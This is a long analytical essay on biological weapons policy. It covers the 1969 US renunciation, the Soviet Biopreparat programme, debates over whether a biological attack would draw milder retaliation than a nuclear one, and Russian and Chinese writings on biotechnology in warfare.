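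Nixon's order confined the programme to defensive research, with one exception that became important later. It allowed work on "offensive aspects" of biological agents where this was necessary to decide what defences the country needed. A government that trusted the United States could see this as sensible, since nobody can design a vaccine without knowing what it has to stop, but a suspicious one could see it as a loophole.

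Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years.

### Britain and France

Britain had already made a similar choice. In the late 1940s its planners gave research on biological weapons the same high priority as atomic research. After Britain tested its first atomic bomb in 1952, the government let offensive biological work lapse over the rest of the decade and kept only defensive research. Denis Healey, the defence secretary, told a parliamentary committee in 1968 that Britain had not felt it needed biological weapons for retaliation because it had nuclear ones. The treaty Britain proposed the following year therefore did not require it to give up anything it still wanted.

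France resumed work on biological weapons after the Second World War but lost interest as its nuclear programme advanced. It tested a nuclear bomb in 1960 and made nuclear weapons the basis of its independent defence. France banned biological weapons by law in 1972 but stayed out of the BWC until 1984 because the treaty had no means of verification. In both countries, nuclear weapons took over the main strategic role anyone had found for biological ones, which was to threaten an enemy's cities.

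### Why the Soviet programme grew

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a second, much more ambitious phase that began in the early 1970s, just as Moscow was joining the BWC. The government wanted to apply the new science of molecular biology to weapons. It placed much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that also made ordinary medicines.

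Victor Issraelyan, a Soviet arms control diplomat, later recalled that the defence ministry went along with the BWC because the treaty provided for no international control. This explains why the treaty did not stop the Soviet programme, but not why Moscow wanted a bigger one.

One reason the Soviet Union built more was that many Soviet officials did not believe Nixon had ended the American programme. They assumed that the United States had moved it somewhere secret, as they were about to do with theirs. Suspicious officials could cite the continuing American defensive research as evidence. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later defected, wrote that he believed the programme still existed until December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no sign of it.

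American intelligence may have made Soviet suspicion worse. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, wrote in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports that a secret American biological programme continued after 1969. If he is right, the deception undermined a renunciation that others in the American government wanted the world to believe. But no one has shown that these reports caused the Soviet expansion, and Soviet officials who already assumed that Washington was cheating might have expanded their programme without them.

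Soviet institutions also had a lot to gain from the programme. Under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded the state to reject modern genetics, and Soviet biology was still far behind in the early 1970s. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, promoted the military uses of molecular biology, and the army paid for laboratories and equipment that biologists could not easily have got otherwise. The generals in charge of biological weapons got a larger organisation to run. Cross and Carus think internal politics, bureaucratic interests and perceptions of threat were the main reasons for the few large military programmes, including the Soviet one.

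The American programme had scientific advocates, but by 1969 it also had critics in Congress, the press and the universities, and an elected president could gain from closing it. Soviet critics had no similar opportunity, because the work was a state secret and, after 1975, also violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Very few people there knew enough to ask what the weapons were for. Koblentz argues that secrecy generally makes it harder for civilian leaders to control biological weapons programmes.

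### What the Soviet weapons were for

In 1969 American intelligence believed that Soviet doctrine treated chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction, for use in retaliation during a general nuclear war. Mauroni records that Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, prepared a briefing on this for the meeting of 18 November, but he also wrote in his notes that American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was "very limited".

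Alibek later gave a broadly similar account, describing biological weapons as part of preparations for a total war with the United States in which both sides would also use nuclear weapons. Some were for attacks on distant cities, and others for military targets well behind the front. He was a senior scientist and manager in the programme rather than a war planner, so his account is more reliable on what Biopreparat made than on how the general staff would have used it.

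Leitenberg and Zilinskas found little evidence of a Soviet doctrine for using biological weapons on the battlefield. Cross and Carus cite their work for the conclusion that the record is so sparse that the military may never have developed one. That would be surprising for a programme that lasted more than six decades and is believed to have produced effective munitions. It would fit the bureaucratic explanation, since an organisation can keep growing without anyone deciding how an army would use what it makes. But secrecy could also explain the gap, because war plans for a banned weapon would be among the last papers any government released.

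Of the possible purposes of the Soviet programme, deterrence fits the evidence least well, because Moscow kept the programme secret. If the weapons had a strategic purpose, they were more likely meant to add to the destruction in a war that had already started.

The National Security Council staff considered Soviet use of biological weapons alongside or after nuclear ones a "credible but tenuous threat". American officials did not want the same capability because they thought a country already devastated by nuclear weapons would hardly be worth attacking again. Soviet planners may have disagreed, perhaps because they thought more about how an enemy would recover from a nuclear war. Or they may never have compared the two weapons as carefully as the Americans did. There is no Soviet equivalent of the 1969 minutes that would settle the question.

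### Exposure and Yeltsin's admission

Western governments had suspected a breach since at least the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Cross and Carus cite a former director of the US National Intelligence Council who called the failure to see how large the programme was the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War. Vladimir Pasechnik's defection to Britain in 1989 led the American and British governments to confront Mikhail Gorbachev's government privately in 1990. Experts from both countries visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Soviet officials told them the work was defensive.

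Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, abandoned this story within weeks of the Soviet Union's collapse at the end of 1991. In January 1992 he acknowledged that the country had not complied fully with the BWC, and in April he decreed an end to offensive work. Russia then told the treaty's other members that the offensive programme had continued until March 1992, seventeen years after the treaty came into force.

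In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's laboratories. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s after disputes about access, and Russia never opened its main military biological sites to foreign inspectors. Yeltsin's admission is strong evidence that the Soviet programme existed, because he gained nothing by inventing a treaty violation. But he was relying on reports from the same officials who had hidden the work, so his admission is weaker evidence that everything stopped in 1992.

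### What 1969 proves

Many people read the American renunciation as a sign that biological weapons are militarily useless, because the country with the most advanced Western programme examined them carefully, decided that they had no clear purpose and destroyed them. Cross and Carus extend this argument to other states. They point out that states with biological weapons have almost never used them, and infer that even those states found little use for them. In their view, governments signed the BWC readily because it banned something that seemed marginal or worthless, and this explains the decline in programmes better than moral revulsion does.

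Koblentz replies that biological weapons were marginal for the United States in particular, because it was already strong in nuclear and conventional arms. A state without those advantages might judge them differently. The wording of the 1969 papers supports him. Nixon's advisers repeatedly compared biological weapons with the country's other options. They judged nuclear weapons sufficient for deterrence and chemical weapons better for a limited response, and they expected an all-out war to be nuclear anyway.

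The history of the programme also fits Koblentz's reading, because the United States came to need biological weapons less even as they improved. Tests in the 1960s had made the American weapons more convincing than ever, and *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, describes Nixon as ending it just when 25 years of effort had finally produced results. Over the same period, the American nuclear stockpile had grown from a few thousand warheads in 1956 to a peak of more than 31,000 in 1967.

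However, some of the objections raised in 1969 would apply to any country. Disease takes time to develop and its effects are hard to predict, whoever spreads it, and a weak state could be less able to cope with mistakes. The only use that the National Security Council staff thought plausible was by a strong state against an enemy too weak to escalate, which is almost the reverse of the idea that biological weapons suit the weak.

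The British and French cases do little to settle the question. Both countries had nuclear weapons or were developing them when they lost interest in biological weapons, so their choices are consistent with either reading. The most useful evidence would come from a state that studied biological weapons as thoroughly as the United States did, had no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed ally, and left its records open to historians. No such case is known. Iraq had the right motive, but it built a small arsenal in a hurry and left little sign of a comparable review.

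The Soviet Union was as strong in nuclear and conventional arms as the United States, so on Koblentz's argument it should have found biological weapons marginal too. Koblentz and those who think the weapons useless both have to explain why it spent two more decades building them. Their best answer is that Soviet decisions did not depend mainly on military value, because mistrust of Washington and the interests of powerful institutions would have kept the programme growing anyway. If that is correct, neither the size of the Soviet arsenal nor Nixon's renunciation proves whether biological weapons are useful.

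Mauroni argues that chemical and biological weapons were useful even to the superpowers, because each side needed them to deter the other from using its own and because they provided a buffer between conventional and nuclear war. Most of his examples concern chemical weapons, and Nixon's advisers mostly took a similar view of those. Biological weapons would provide a buffer only if an enemy treated a biological attack as less serious than a nuclear one.

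## The argument that a biological attack would provoke less than a nuclear one

A nuclear explosion in war would end a practice of non-use that has lasted since 1945, and the whole world would hear of it within hours. Disease outbreaks happen every year, and governments usually respond with public health measures. Some strategists therefore think that a state could use biological weapons against a nuclear-armed opponent and face a much milder response than if it had used nuclear ones.

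The argument holds that biological weapons would reduce both q, the chance of retaliation, and L, the loss it would cause. It has five premises: the effects can be limited or temporary, property survives, harm appears slowly, responsibility is doubtful, and there is no agreed threshold for retaliation. Limited effects, intact property and the lack of a threshold would make a victim less willing to retaliate, while slow harm and doubtful responsibility would make it less able to.

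### Limited effects and intact property

Koblentz thinks biological weapons may be most useful well behind the front, where weeks of illness could keep an army from moving and supplying its forces. An aggressor that used incapacitating agents this way might take what it wanted "without provoking regime-threatening retaliation" from a nuclear-armed opponent. The claim covers only retaliation that threatens the aggressor's government, so the victim could still respond with air strikes, sanctions or a longer war. Koblentz offers this as a possibility, and no state is known to have tried it against a nuclear power.

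However, attacks that achieve more militarily also tend to cause more anger. If a government lost an ally's territory because its troops were too ill to fight, their recovery would do little to reduce its anger. An attack mild enough for the government to overlook would probably achieve little. The attacker needs a result between these two, and biological weapons are poorly suited to producing one because their effects are hard to predict.

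Koblentz also points out that biological weapons leave roads, factories and cities standing, so an expansionist state could capture them intact. This gives an attacker a good reason to want such weapons, but it is little help in predicting how the victim would respond. People do not necessarily find a weapon more acceptable because it spares buildings. In 1977, news that the United States planned to build neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation and do less blast damage than other nuclear weapons, caused protests in Western Europe. Many critics were particularly offended that the bomb would kill people and spare property.

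How limited a biological attack seems also depends on the nuclear attack it is compared with. Williams and Giordano (2023), in *Miniaturization as a Grail in the Third Nuclear Age*, expect some states to want accurate nuclear weapons with yields of only tens or hundreds of tons of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb. They think a government might use one against an airfield, believing that the United States would not respond with its far larger weapons. If they are right, biological weapons lose some of their supposed advantage, because an attacker hoping for a mild response could also consider a very small nuclear weapon. But even the smallest nuclear explosion would break the practice of not using nuclear weapons, and the victim's allies might demand a strong response for that reason alone.

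### Delay and doubt

Because infections take days to develop, a government would have much more time to decide how to respond to a biological attack than if it feared that a nuclear attack was about to destroy its missiles. But delay does not necessarily make a government more lenient. The United States began bombing Afghanistan 26 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, having used the time to find allies and move forces. Delay would help an attacker most in a short war, which might end before the victim was ready to retaliate.

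Doubt about who was responsible could protect an attacker for longer. Koblentz gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released biological agents about a dozen times in the early 1990s. Nobody noticed the releases until the cult's leaders were tried years later. However, the cult had used harmless strains by mistake, so the case shows that a failed attack can stay secret but is much weaker evidence about an attack that puts hundreds of soldiers in hospital.

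A chapter in *Strategic Assessment 2020*, edited by Thomas Lynch (2020) for the US National Defense University, lists features that might attract states to biological weapons in "gray zone" operations, which are hostile acts below the level of open war. These features include ambiguity, nonlethality, delay and the great anxiety that any outbreak can cause. That anxiety, however, might push a government to act before it was sure of the facts.

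A government can also retaliate without the proof a court would require. In peacetime it might have to consider many possible sources of an outbreak, including terrorists and its own laboratories. But if a rare disease appeared at several of its bases just before an invasion, it would probably suspect the invader at once. Doubt about who was responsible is therefore likely to protect an attacker less in a war, when the attacker has the most to gain from using the weapon.

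### The missing threshold

The legal threshold is clear, because BWC members have agreed that the treaty forbids any use of biological weapons. But they have not agreed on what should happen to a state that uses them.

The closest evidence comes from chemical weapons. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *The International Legal Framework for Management of the Chemical Weapons Prohibition* (2026), their recent use in Ukraine, Syria, Sudan, Britain and Malaysia has shown how hard it is to organise an effective joint response. In 2013 a sarin attack in the Syrian district of Ghouta may have killed more than 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes but accepted a Russian-brokered plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria went on using them, and the United States bombed Syrian government targets in 2017 and 2018 without trying to overthrow the regime.

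Mauroni (2022), in *Envisioning a New Strategy to Counter Great Power Use of Weapons*, expects nuclear-armed states to have even more freedom. He thinks China's leaders could, short of war, threaten their neighbours with weapons of mass destruction without worrying about US military retaliation.

These cases support the argument only for small attacks or weakly protected victims. The Syrians who died in Ghouta had no nuclear-armed ally. The 2018 nerve agent attack in Britain, a nuclear-armed NATO member, killed one person, and Western governments responded by expelling more than a hundred Russian diplomats. None of this shows what a nuclear power would do if an enemy disabled a large part of its army. Because there is no threshold, the attacker also cannot know how far it can go before it provokes a much stronger response.

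### Limited use in a war over Taiwan

*Will China Force a Rethink of Biological Warfare?* (Mauroni and Cross, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It concludes that the United States could not deter China from making limited use of biological agents in such a war.

Mauroni and Cross give several reasons why threats of retaliation would fail. A nuclear response would not be credible if the attack had caused few American casualties. Chinese leaders would not fear additional American strikes while they were taking Taiwan, which they regard as essential to China's national revival. American leaders would avoid a disproportionate response because of China's nuclear arsenal and its conventional superiority in the region. Mauroni and Cross compare this with Russia's use of banned non-lethal chemical agents in Ukraine. They do not expect deterrence by denial to work either,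 because the United States and its partners have not invested enough in defences against disease.

Their point about additional strikes is the most important one. Deterring a country from using a particular weapon during a war depends on the extra punishment it expects for using it. If China was fighting the United States, it would already be suffering much of the conventional damage Washington could threaten. Unless the United States was willing to use nuclear weapons, it might have little further punishment to threaten.

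This is compatible with Cross's wider view, which he set out with Carus, that states have rarely found much use for biological weapons. Even if nobody would punish an attack, a state might refrain from it because it expected to gain almost nothing. On Cross's account, low expected gains have done more than fear of retaliation to keep these weapons out of war.

Mauroni and Cross keep to that view for large-scale attacks, which they call obsolete. They describe biological weapons as a supplement to conventional and nuclear ones, of limited use in a few situations where an advanced country doubts that its conventional forces are enough. They think Taiwan could be one of these, because China dominates the region militarily but would still find it hard to land an army on the island.

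They give little evidence that biological weapons would make the landing easier, and they acknowledge that reliable public information about any Chinese offensive programme is scarce. Their case depends largely on what new biotechnology might make possible and on Chinese officers' writings about it, and those writings can be interpreted in more than one way.

They may also underestimate the extra punishment China would face. Japan might be more willing to join the war if China had used a banned weapon, and the United States might attack targets on the Chinese mainland that it had left alone. China would also have a political reason for restraint, since it claims the Taiwanese as its own people and intends to govern them after the war. Mauroni and Cross are most convincing about an attack that causes few American casualties. They say less about one that disables enough American troops to decide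 the campaign, although that would be more useful to China.

### Why the response might be just as strong

If the disease is contagious, the attacker cannot confine the harm to its enemy. The chapter in Lynch's volume gives this as one reason for the long-standing consensus that biological weapons are not useful in war. For example, *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era* (Pilch and Pomper, 2020) reports nearly 10,000 cases of cholera and 1,700 deaths among Japanese soldiers after an apparent Japanese attack on Changteh, China, in 1941.

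An epidemic that crossed borders could also bring new enemies into the war. Germany's submarine attacks on neutral shipping helped bring the United States into the First World War in 1917, and an epidemic might kill far more neutral citizens than those attacks did. The attacker could avoid this danger by using a disease that does not spread between people, so the objection applies only to contagious weapons.

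Even a non-contagious outbreak could lead the victim's government to assume that a larger attack was coming, because it would not know whether the first was over. If the sick included soldiers who operated its nuclear weapons, it might fear that the enemy was trying to disarm it. A state that had used one nuclear weapon could publicly promise to stop there, but a state that had secretly caused an outbreak could not do so without admitting what it had done. Such secrecy makes it much harder to keep a war limited, because each side needs to understand the limits the other is observing.

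Governments have used force over much less than an actual attack. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that it suspected of links to chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. Some officials doubted the intelligence. According to an account quoted by Koblentz, Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, asked what officials would say if they spared the plant and terrorists then released nerve gas in the New York subway. The 2003 invasion of Iraq, launched partly over biological weapons that did not exist, overthrew the country's government. However, neither Sudan nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. Governments would probably be more cautious about attacking a nuclear-armed suspect, which is why Mauroni and Cross focus on China.

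Politicians and diplomats also class biological weapons with nuclear ones. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include atomic weapons and "lethal chemical and biological weapons", and governments have used the term in roughly that sense ever since. A leader who had spent years describing the two weapons as equally unacceptable might find it hard to justify a weak response to a biological attack. Several nuclear powers have also said, with varying clarity, that they might answer one with nuclear weapons.

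Classing biological and nuclear weapons together as weapons of mass destruction does not oblige a government to respond to both in the same way. Williams and Giordano argue that applying the label to every chemical, biological and nuclear weapon makes it harder to judge which uses are most dangerous. Mauroni reserves the term for weapons that can kill or injure more than a thousand people in a single event. The 1948 definition covers only lethal agents, so a government that wanted to avoid escalation could say that an incapacitating attack fell outside it.

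### Mistaking a natural outbreak for an attack

Pilch and Pomper worry more that a nuclear-armed state might mistake a natural epidemic or a laboratory accident for an attack and respond with nuclear weapons.

They say suspicion would usually be low at first, unless there was a specific warning such as a detector alarm or a tip-off. Investigators would begin with ordinary questions about who was ill, with what, and where they had caught it. This low initial suspicion seems to support the idea that an attacker could escape blame, but the same outbreak would look very different in a crisis.

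Suppose, for illustration, that in peacetime one unusual outbreak in a thousand is deliberate, while officials in a tense crisis put the chance at one in five. Investigators then find evidence that is five times as likely in an attack as in a natural outbreak. This raises the probability of an attack from 0.1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent in peacetime, but from 20 per cent to about 56 per cent in the crisis, where officials would now think an attack more likely than not.

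Some governments are quicker than others to suspect that an outbreak is an attack. North Korea falsely accused the United States of germ warfare during the Korean War, and Pilch and Pomper think it would probably treat an outbreak that began on its territory as deliberate until someone proved otherwise. When plague broke out in western India in 1994, officials initially suspected terrorism. Pilch and Pomper suggest that militants in Kashmir could make a similar situation worse by claiming that a natural outbreak was an attack.

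Further investigation may not settle whether an outbreak was an attack. Tularemia, a disease that people can catch from rodents, spread among German and Soviet troops around Stalingrad in 1942. The usual explanation is that the fighting disrupted the grain harvest and the number of infected rodents grew. Some former Soviet weapons scientists have said that the outbreak was a Soviet attack, and the argument continues more than 80 years later.

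None of these suspicions led to nuclear retaliation or is known to have come close, so the danger, though plausible, has no clear precedent. Pilch and Pomper recommend that governments state how certain they are about the origin of an outbreak before deciding how to respond. They also want nuclear powers to reconsider how they would carry out policies that allow a nuclear response to a biological attack.

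A third party could also deliberately start a war by secretly provoking two other states into fighting each other, a scenario Koblentz discusses as catalytic war. In the 1960s strategists worried that a small nuclear power might do this to the superpowers. The fear faded in the 1970s as the NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and early warning systems became better at tracking missiles and aircraft. Koblentz wrote in 2003 that nothing similar existed for biological attacks. Doubt about the source of an outbreak can therefore help an attacker escape blame in peacetime, but during a crisis it can also put a state that had no part in the outbreak at risk.

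### What each government would know

In a hypothetical crisis over an island between two nuclear-armed states, the attacker could either explode a small nuclear weapon over an air base or deliberately cause an outbreak of a non-contagious disease there. The table shows what each government would probably know.

| Time | Nuclear: attacker | Nuclear: target | Outbreak: attacker | Outbreak: target |
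|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | The weapon worked and the target knows it | The place, the approximate size of the explosion and almost certainly who was responsible | It has made an attack, but not whether anyone is infected | Probably nothing |
| One week | The damage and the target's first response | The approximate number of deaths and, from debris, something about the weapon | Perhaps that people are ill, but not whether the target suspects an attack | Many people are ill, and perhaps which disease they have |
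| One month | Little more about the attack itself | Little more about the attack itself | Roughly how many fell ill, but not what the target has concluded | Roughly when and where people caught the disease, but perhaps not whether it was deliberate or who caused it |

Soon after the nuclear explosion, both governments know what happened and who did it. The target can use those facts to decide on a response, though it still has to guess what the attacker will do next.

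For at least the first few days after the outbreak, the attacker knows more than the target. This advantage could be valuable if the attacker can take the island within a week or two. But the attacker would not know how much damage it had done until well after it was committed, so it could not judge how strong a response to expect. It also would not know whether the target had discovered that the outbreak was an attack and was keeping quiet while it prepared to retaliate.

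### What war games have tested

In February 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, held a workshop built around a war game. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) describes the game's scenario, in which Russia used four nuclear weapons against NATO, while North Korea secretly used biological weapons and later set off a nuclear explosion as a demonstration.

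Players representing South Korea favoured moderate escalation after the biological attacks, enough to make North Korea back down but not so much that its leaders felt they had nothing left to lose. Those representing the United States and its allies generally took a similar approach to Russia's nuclear attack, seeking a response that would "sober but not enrage" Moscow. In games that participants played individually before the workshop, half of those making decisions for the United States chose to escalate at the first decision point. They clearly preferred conventional to nuclear escalation, even though Russia had used nuclear weapons.

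On this evidence, the biological attack did not obviously provoke less than the nuclear one. But the attackers, the victims and the amount of damage also differed, so the game cannot show how much the type of weapon mattered. Some players treated nuclear use as a special case. Those representing Japan expected the United States to respond to Russia with nuclear weapons on a roughly equal scale, because they thought American promises to protect allies were at stake.

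An Atlantic Council exercise set in 2030 gives more support to the idea of a milder response, although it involved chemical weapons. Garlauskas, Gilbert and Imai (2025), in *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia*, report that North Korea attacked two South Korean military sites with chemical weapons. The United States and South Korea replied with a conventional strike on a chemical weapons site, and Washington sent limited reinforcements. When North Korea later exploded a small nuclear weapon, ostensibly aimed at a South Korean destroyer, the American teams could not agree on a response. Their proposals ranged from conventional precision strikes to a nuclear strike near Pyongyang. However, the nuclear explosion came after further fighting and a Chinese intervention, so the players may have been reacting to the whole course of the war.

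Proud Prophet, an older game that the United States held in secret in 1983, had a very different result. It reportedly included a Soviet chemical and biological attack in Germany that NATO answered with small nuclear weapons, after which the two sides escalated until the war was out of control. Because the attack used both kinds of weapon, it is impossible to tell which one the players were responding to. NTI, an American security organisation, has run an exercise about a biological attack that spread around the world, but it tested international coordination, not retaliation.

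None of these games measured whether a biological attack provokes less than a nuclear one. To do that, researchers would have to give many teams the same crisis and the same number of casualties, and change only the weapon. They would also need to run the game both with and without telling players who was responsible for the outbreak. Otherwise, they could not tell whether restraint came from a milder view of biological weapons or from doubt about whom to punish.

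## What Russian and Chinese leaders and officers have written

Analysts who think Moscow or Beijing would expect a mild response to a biological attack often rely on a few Russian and Chinese texts, which they read as calling new biological weapons more usable than nuclear ones. The writers range from a future president to a professor at a military medical school. A quotation's value as evidence depends on who wrote it, for whom, and whether anyone had to act on it.

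### Putin's article of February 2012

The most important Russian text is one of a series of essays that Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, published while campaigning to return as president. It appeared in the government's newspaper, *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, on 20 February 2012, two weeks before the election. Most of it defends a plan to spend about 23 trillion roubles on the armed forces over ten years.

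In *Being strong*, Putin (2012) predicts that precise conventional missiles, space systems and cyberspace will shape future wars. Further in the future, he expects beam, geophysical, wave, genetic and psychophysical weapons, which use "different physical principles". In RT's English text, he says these will be as effective as nuclear weapons but "more 'acceptable' from the political and military point of view". He therefore expects the nuclear balance to gradually matter less in deterring aggression.

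Putin's Russian phrase means "acceptable" in political and military terms. Another translation has "political and military ideology", which sounds as if Russia had a doctrine approving of such weapons. Putin puts "acceptable" in quotation marks and does not say who would find the weapons acceptable. He could mean the leaders who order their use, world opinion or the country under attack. Only the last would imply milder retaliation.

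Putin does not mention biological weapons by name. *Russian Biodefensive Efforts and Apparent Concerns* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes the Russian defence ministry's definition of a genetic weapon as one that damages people's hereditary material, possibly using viruses, and causes diseases their children can inherit. The BWC would ban such a weapon if it used viruses, but the idea is much more speculative than the weapons the Soviet Union built. The list also includes the even stranger idea of geophysical weapons, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Declares His Defense Agenda for the Next Decade* explains as devices for causing earthquakes on distant continents. It calls Putin's article a mix of "valid points and fantasies".

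The rest of the article suggests that Putin was making a forecast. He asks planners to look 30 to 50 years ahead, and his planned purchases for the coming decade include more than 400 long-range missiles and eight missile submarines, but no genetic weapons. He says nuclear forces will keep their role at least until Russia has new weapons of nearly equal power, such as high-precision weapons. But he describes the new technologies as new instruments for achieving political and strategic goals, not only as a foreign threat, and an official could easily conclude that Russia should acquire them.

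### What Russian officials did next

Anatoly Serdyukov, the defence minister, seems to have drawn that conclusion. On 22 March 2012 he told Putin that his ministry would draw up a plan to carry out 28 tasks from the campaign essays. One was to develop "weapons based on new physical principles", which again included genetic weapons. The American journalist David Hoffman wrote in a column that the published transcript showed no reaction from Putin. He called Serdyukov's remark "loose talk" that Putin should have stopped, although he thought the original essay had only made the general point that genetically engineered pathogens could be a future threat. Three months before Serdyukov spoke, Russia had assured the other members of the BWC that it "fully and unwaveringly" met its obligations.

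Zilinskas and Mauger report in *Biosecurity in Putin's Russia* that the remark caused concern in Russia and abroad, and that the government deleted it from the public transcript. Zilinskas also mentions a later clarification that Putin had meant defence against such weapons, but he puts a question mark beside it. The deletion is hard to interpret, because a government would want to remove the remark whether the minister had spoken carelessly or had revealed a real plan.

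Putin dismissed Serdyukov in November 2012 over alleged fraud. In a 2016 paper for the CSWMD, a research centre at the US National Defense University, Zilinskas assumed that the 28 tasks remained in force because he had no information to the contrary. That is a reasonable working assumption, but not evidence that anyone built a weapon.

Alexander Golts, a Russian journalist who writes about the military, says in *The Miracle-Industrial Complex* (2012) that he first dismissed the passage as a ridiculous campaign promise. He began to worry when the state seemed ready to pay for the promised work. He expected the money to go to pseudoscience, because Russian research had decayed and the arms industry could not even mass-produce Soviet-era designs.

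Golts thought that Putin's circle feared technological change would devalue the nuclear arsenal, their most important inheritance from the Soviet Union. If he was right, that would explain why Putin compared every new weapon with nuclear ones, and the passage was mainly about the future of Russia's nuclear deterrent, with genetics as one example among several.

*Being Strong*, an abridged English version published by HuffPost UK for foreign readers, leaves out the passage on genetic weapons. A note at the end directs readers to the full English text on the prime minister's website, so the omission is poor evidence of an attempt to hide the passage.

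In February 2024 Putin told the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson that advances in genetics were comparable in scale to the arrival of nuclear weapons, and he called for international talks to regulate them, according to Shok's *Health and Security in Russia*. He had made the same comparison in 2012, but this time he spoke of genetics as a danger and did not describe it as a useful instrument for Russia.

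### The Chinese authors

The Chinese quotations come from officers and academics of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, not from national leaders. The table lists the texts foreign analysts cite most and one by a lesser-known officer, Du Chao.

| Date | Text | Author and position | Main readers | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | "Ultramicro, Nonlethal, and Reversible" | Guo Jiwei, a colonel at a military medical university, with Yang Xuesen | American officers, in a US Army journal | Personal |
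| 2006 | An article on the "command" of biotechnology | Guo | American military doctors | Personal |
| 2010 | *War for Biological Dominance* | Guo, as a professor | Chinese readers | Personal |
| 2015 | *China's Future Warfare and Environmental Security* | Du Chao, a colonel or senior colonel who taught at an army academy in Nanjing | PLA students and the public | Personal |
| 2017 | *The New High Ground for War* | Zhang Shibo, a retired general and former president of the PLA's National Defense University | PLA students and officers | Personal, from an official press |
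| 2017 and 2020 | *The Science of Military Strategy* | A team at the National Defense University | Senior PLA officers | Core textbook |

### Guo Jiwei on "merciful" warfare

Guo worked at the Third Military Medical University in Chongqing. He used "ultramicro" to mean acting at the scale of genes and proteins, and "reversible" to mean that the side using the weapon could later undo the harm. An article in War on the Rocks, an American military affairs outlet, calls his 2005 essay "seminal" and treats it as the first of several signs of growing Chinese interest in advanced biological weapons. It quotes his prediction that biotechnology would "vastly enrich the military's ability to defend and attack".

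In his second article, Guo argued that "command" of biotechnology was "feasible and inevitable". He borrowed from older theories about command of the sea and the air, in which the side that controls a domain can use it freely and deny it to the enemy. Guo expected command of biotechnology to win wars in an "ultramicro, nonlethal, reversible, and merciful way". The title of his 2010 book uses the term *zhishengquan*, which is formed like the Chinese word for command of the air.

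Guo comes closer than any other Chinese author in the table to saying that biological weapons would be easier to use than nuclear ones. A government could more easily justify a weapon that killed nobody and whose effects it could reverse. But Guo mostly argues that such weapons would be merciful, which does not guarantee that the country attacked would retaliate mildly, and the weapons he described did not exist.

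Guo also published both articles in English in American military journals, and a journal for special operations medics later reprinted the second. Someone revealing a secret Chinese plan would be unlikely to publish it there, so Guo was more probably a military doctor arguing that his field deserved more attention.

Foreign writers have long discussed Guo's ideas. The Indian policy brief *'Zhishengquan' and the Military Pursuit of Biotechnology* (Ramanujam, 2019) uses his term in its title and describes human cells and minds as the last space into which the battlefield can expand. Another Indian study, CENJOWS's *China Weaponising Biotech* (2020), gives his rank as senior colonel, one grade below major general. It repeats, almost word for word, a sentence about Chinese strategists from the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Military Biotech Frontier* (2019). Several foreign articles that quote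 Guo may therefore rely on only one or two independent readings of his work.

Other military doctors have had more influence. Defense One's *Weaponizing Biotech* (2019) quotes He Fuchu, a major general who ran the PLA's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. He wrote in 2015 that biotechnology would become the new "strategic commanding heights" of national defence, with uses ranging from new materials to "brain control" weapons. He later became vice-president of the Academy of Military Sciences, which leads Chinese military research and has since taken over his old institution. A doctoral student at the medical academy wrote in 2016 that gene editing had great potential as a "military deterrence technology". The dissertation was mainly about improving the performance of China's own troops, and much of the PLA-funded military biology described in Defense One has the same aim.

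### Zhang Shibo and *The Science of Military Strategy*

Zhang Shibo was much more senior than Guo. He had commanded one of China's military regions before heading the National Defense University, whose press published his book. Defense One calls him a retired general, while *Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology And Cognitive Enhancement in Future Warfare* (Wortzel, 2022) gives his rank as lieutenant general. Larry Wortzel, a retired American colonel who served twice as a military attaché in China, saw the book beside course readings at two leading PLA institutions in 2018.

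Zhang treats biology as one of seven new domains of warfare. He writes that modern biotechnology shows "strong signs characteristic of an offensive capability" and raises the possibility of "specific ethnic genetic attacks", weapons designed to harm people of a particular ancestry. Geneticists doubt such a weapon could work, because human populations overlap so much genetically that it would miss many intended victims and harm many other people.

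Zhang alleges that laboratories at the American companies Monsanto and DuPont were isolating the genes of different ethnic groups, and says that someone could turn such work into large-scale weapons. In this part of the book, he is warning Chinese officers about what the United States might do to them. Du Chao makes a similar argument more bluntly. He writes that a small number of biological weapons could have a great effect on the battlefield. He alleges that the United States spends billions of dollars on such weapons at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre in Maryland, and that one project there is a genetically modified bedbug. China therefore needs defences, he argues.

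*The Science of Military Strategy* carries more weight because a team wrote it for teaching. The National Defense University added a section on biology to the 2017 edition. The section lists new biological weapons, bioterrorism, epidemics and ethnic genetic attacks among the ways biology now affects national security, and says these can have "deterrent effects" as well as cause direct harm. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook* describes the August 2020 revision as a core textbook for senior officers on planning and conducting wars. Wortzel compared the two editions and found no substantive difference on biology, so the often-quoted 2020 passage does not reflect a decision made during the COVID-19 pandemic.

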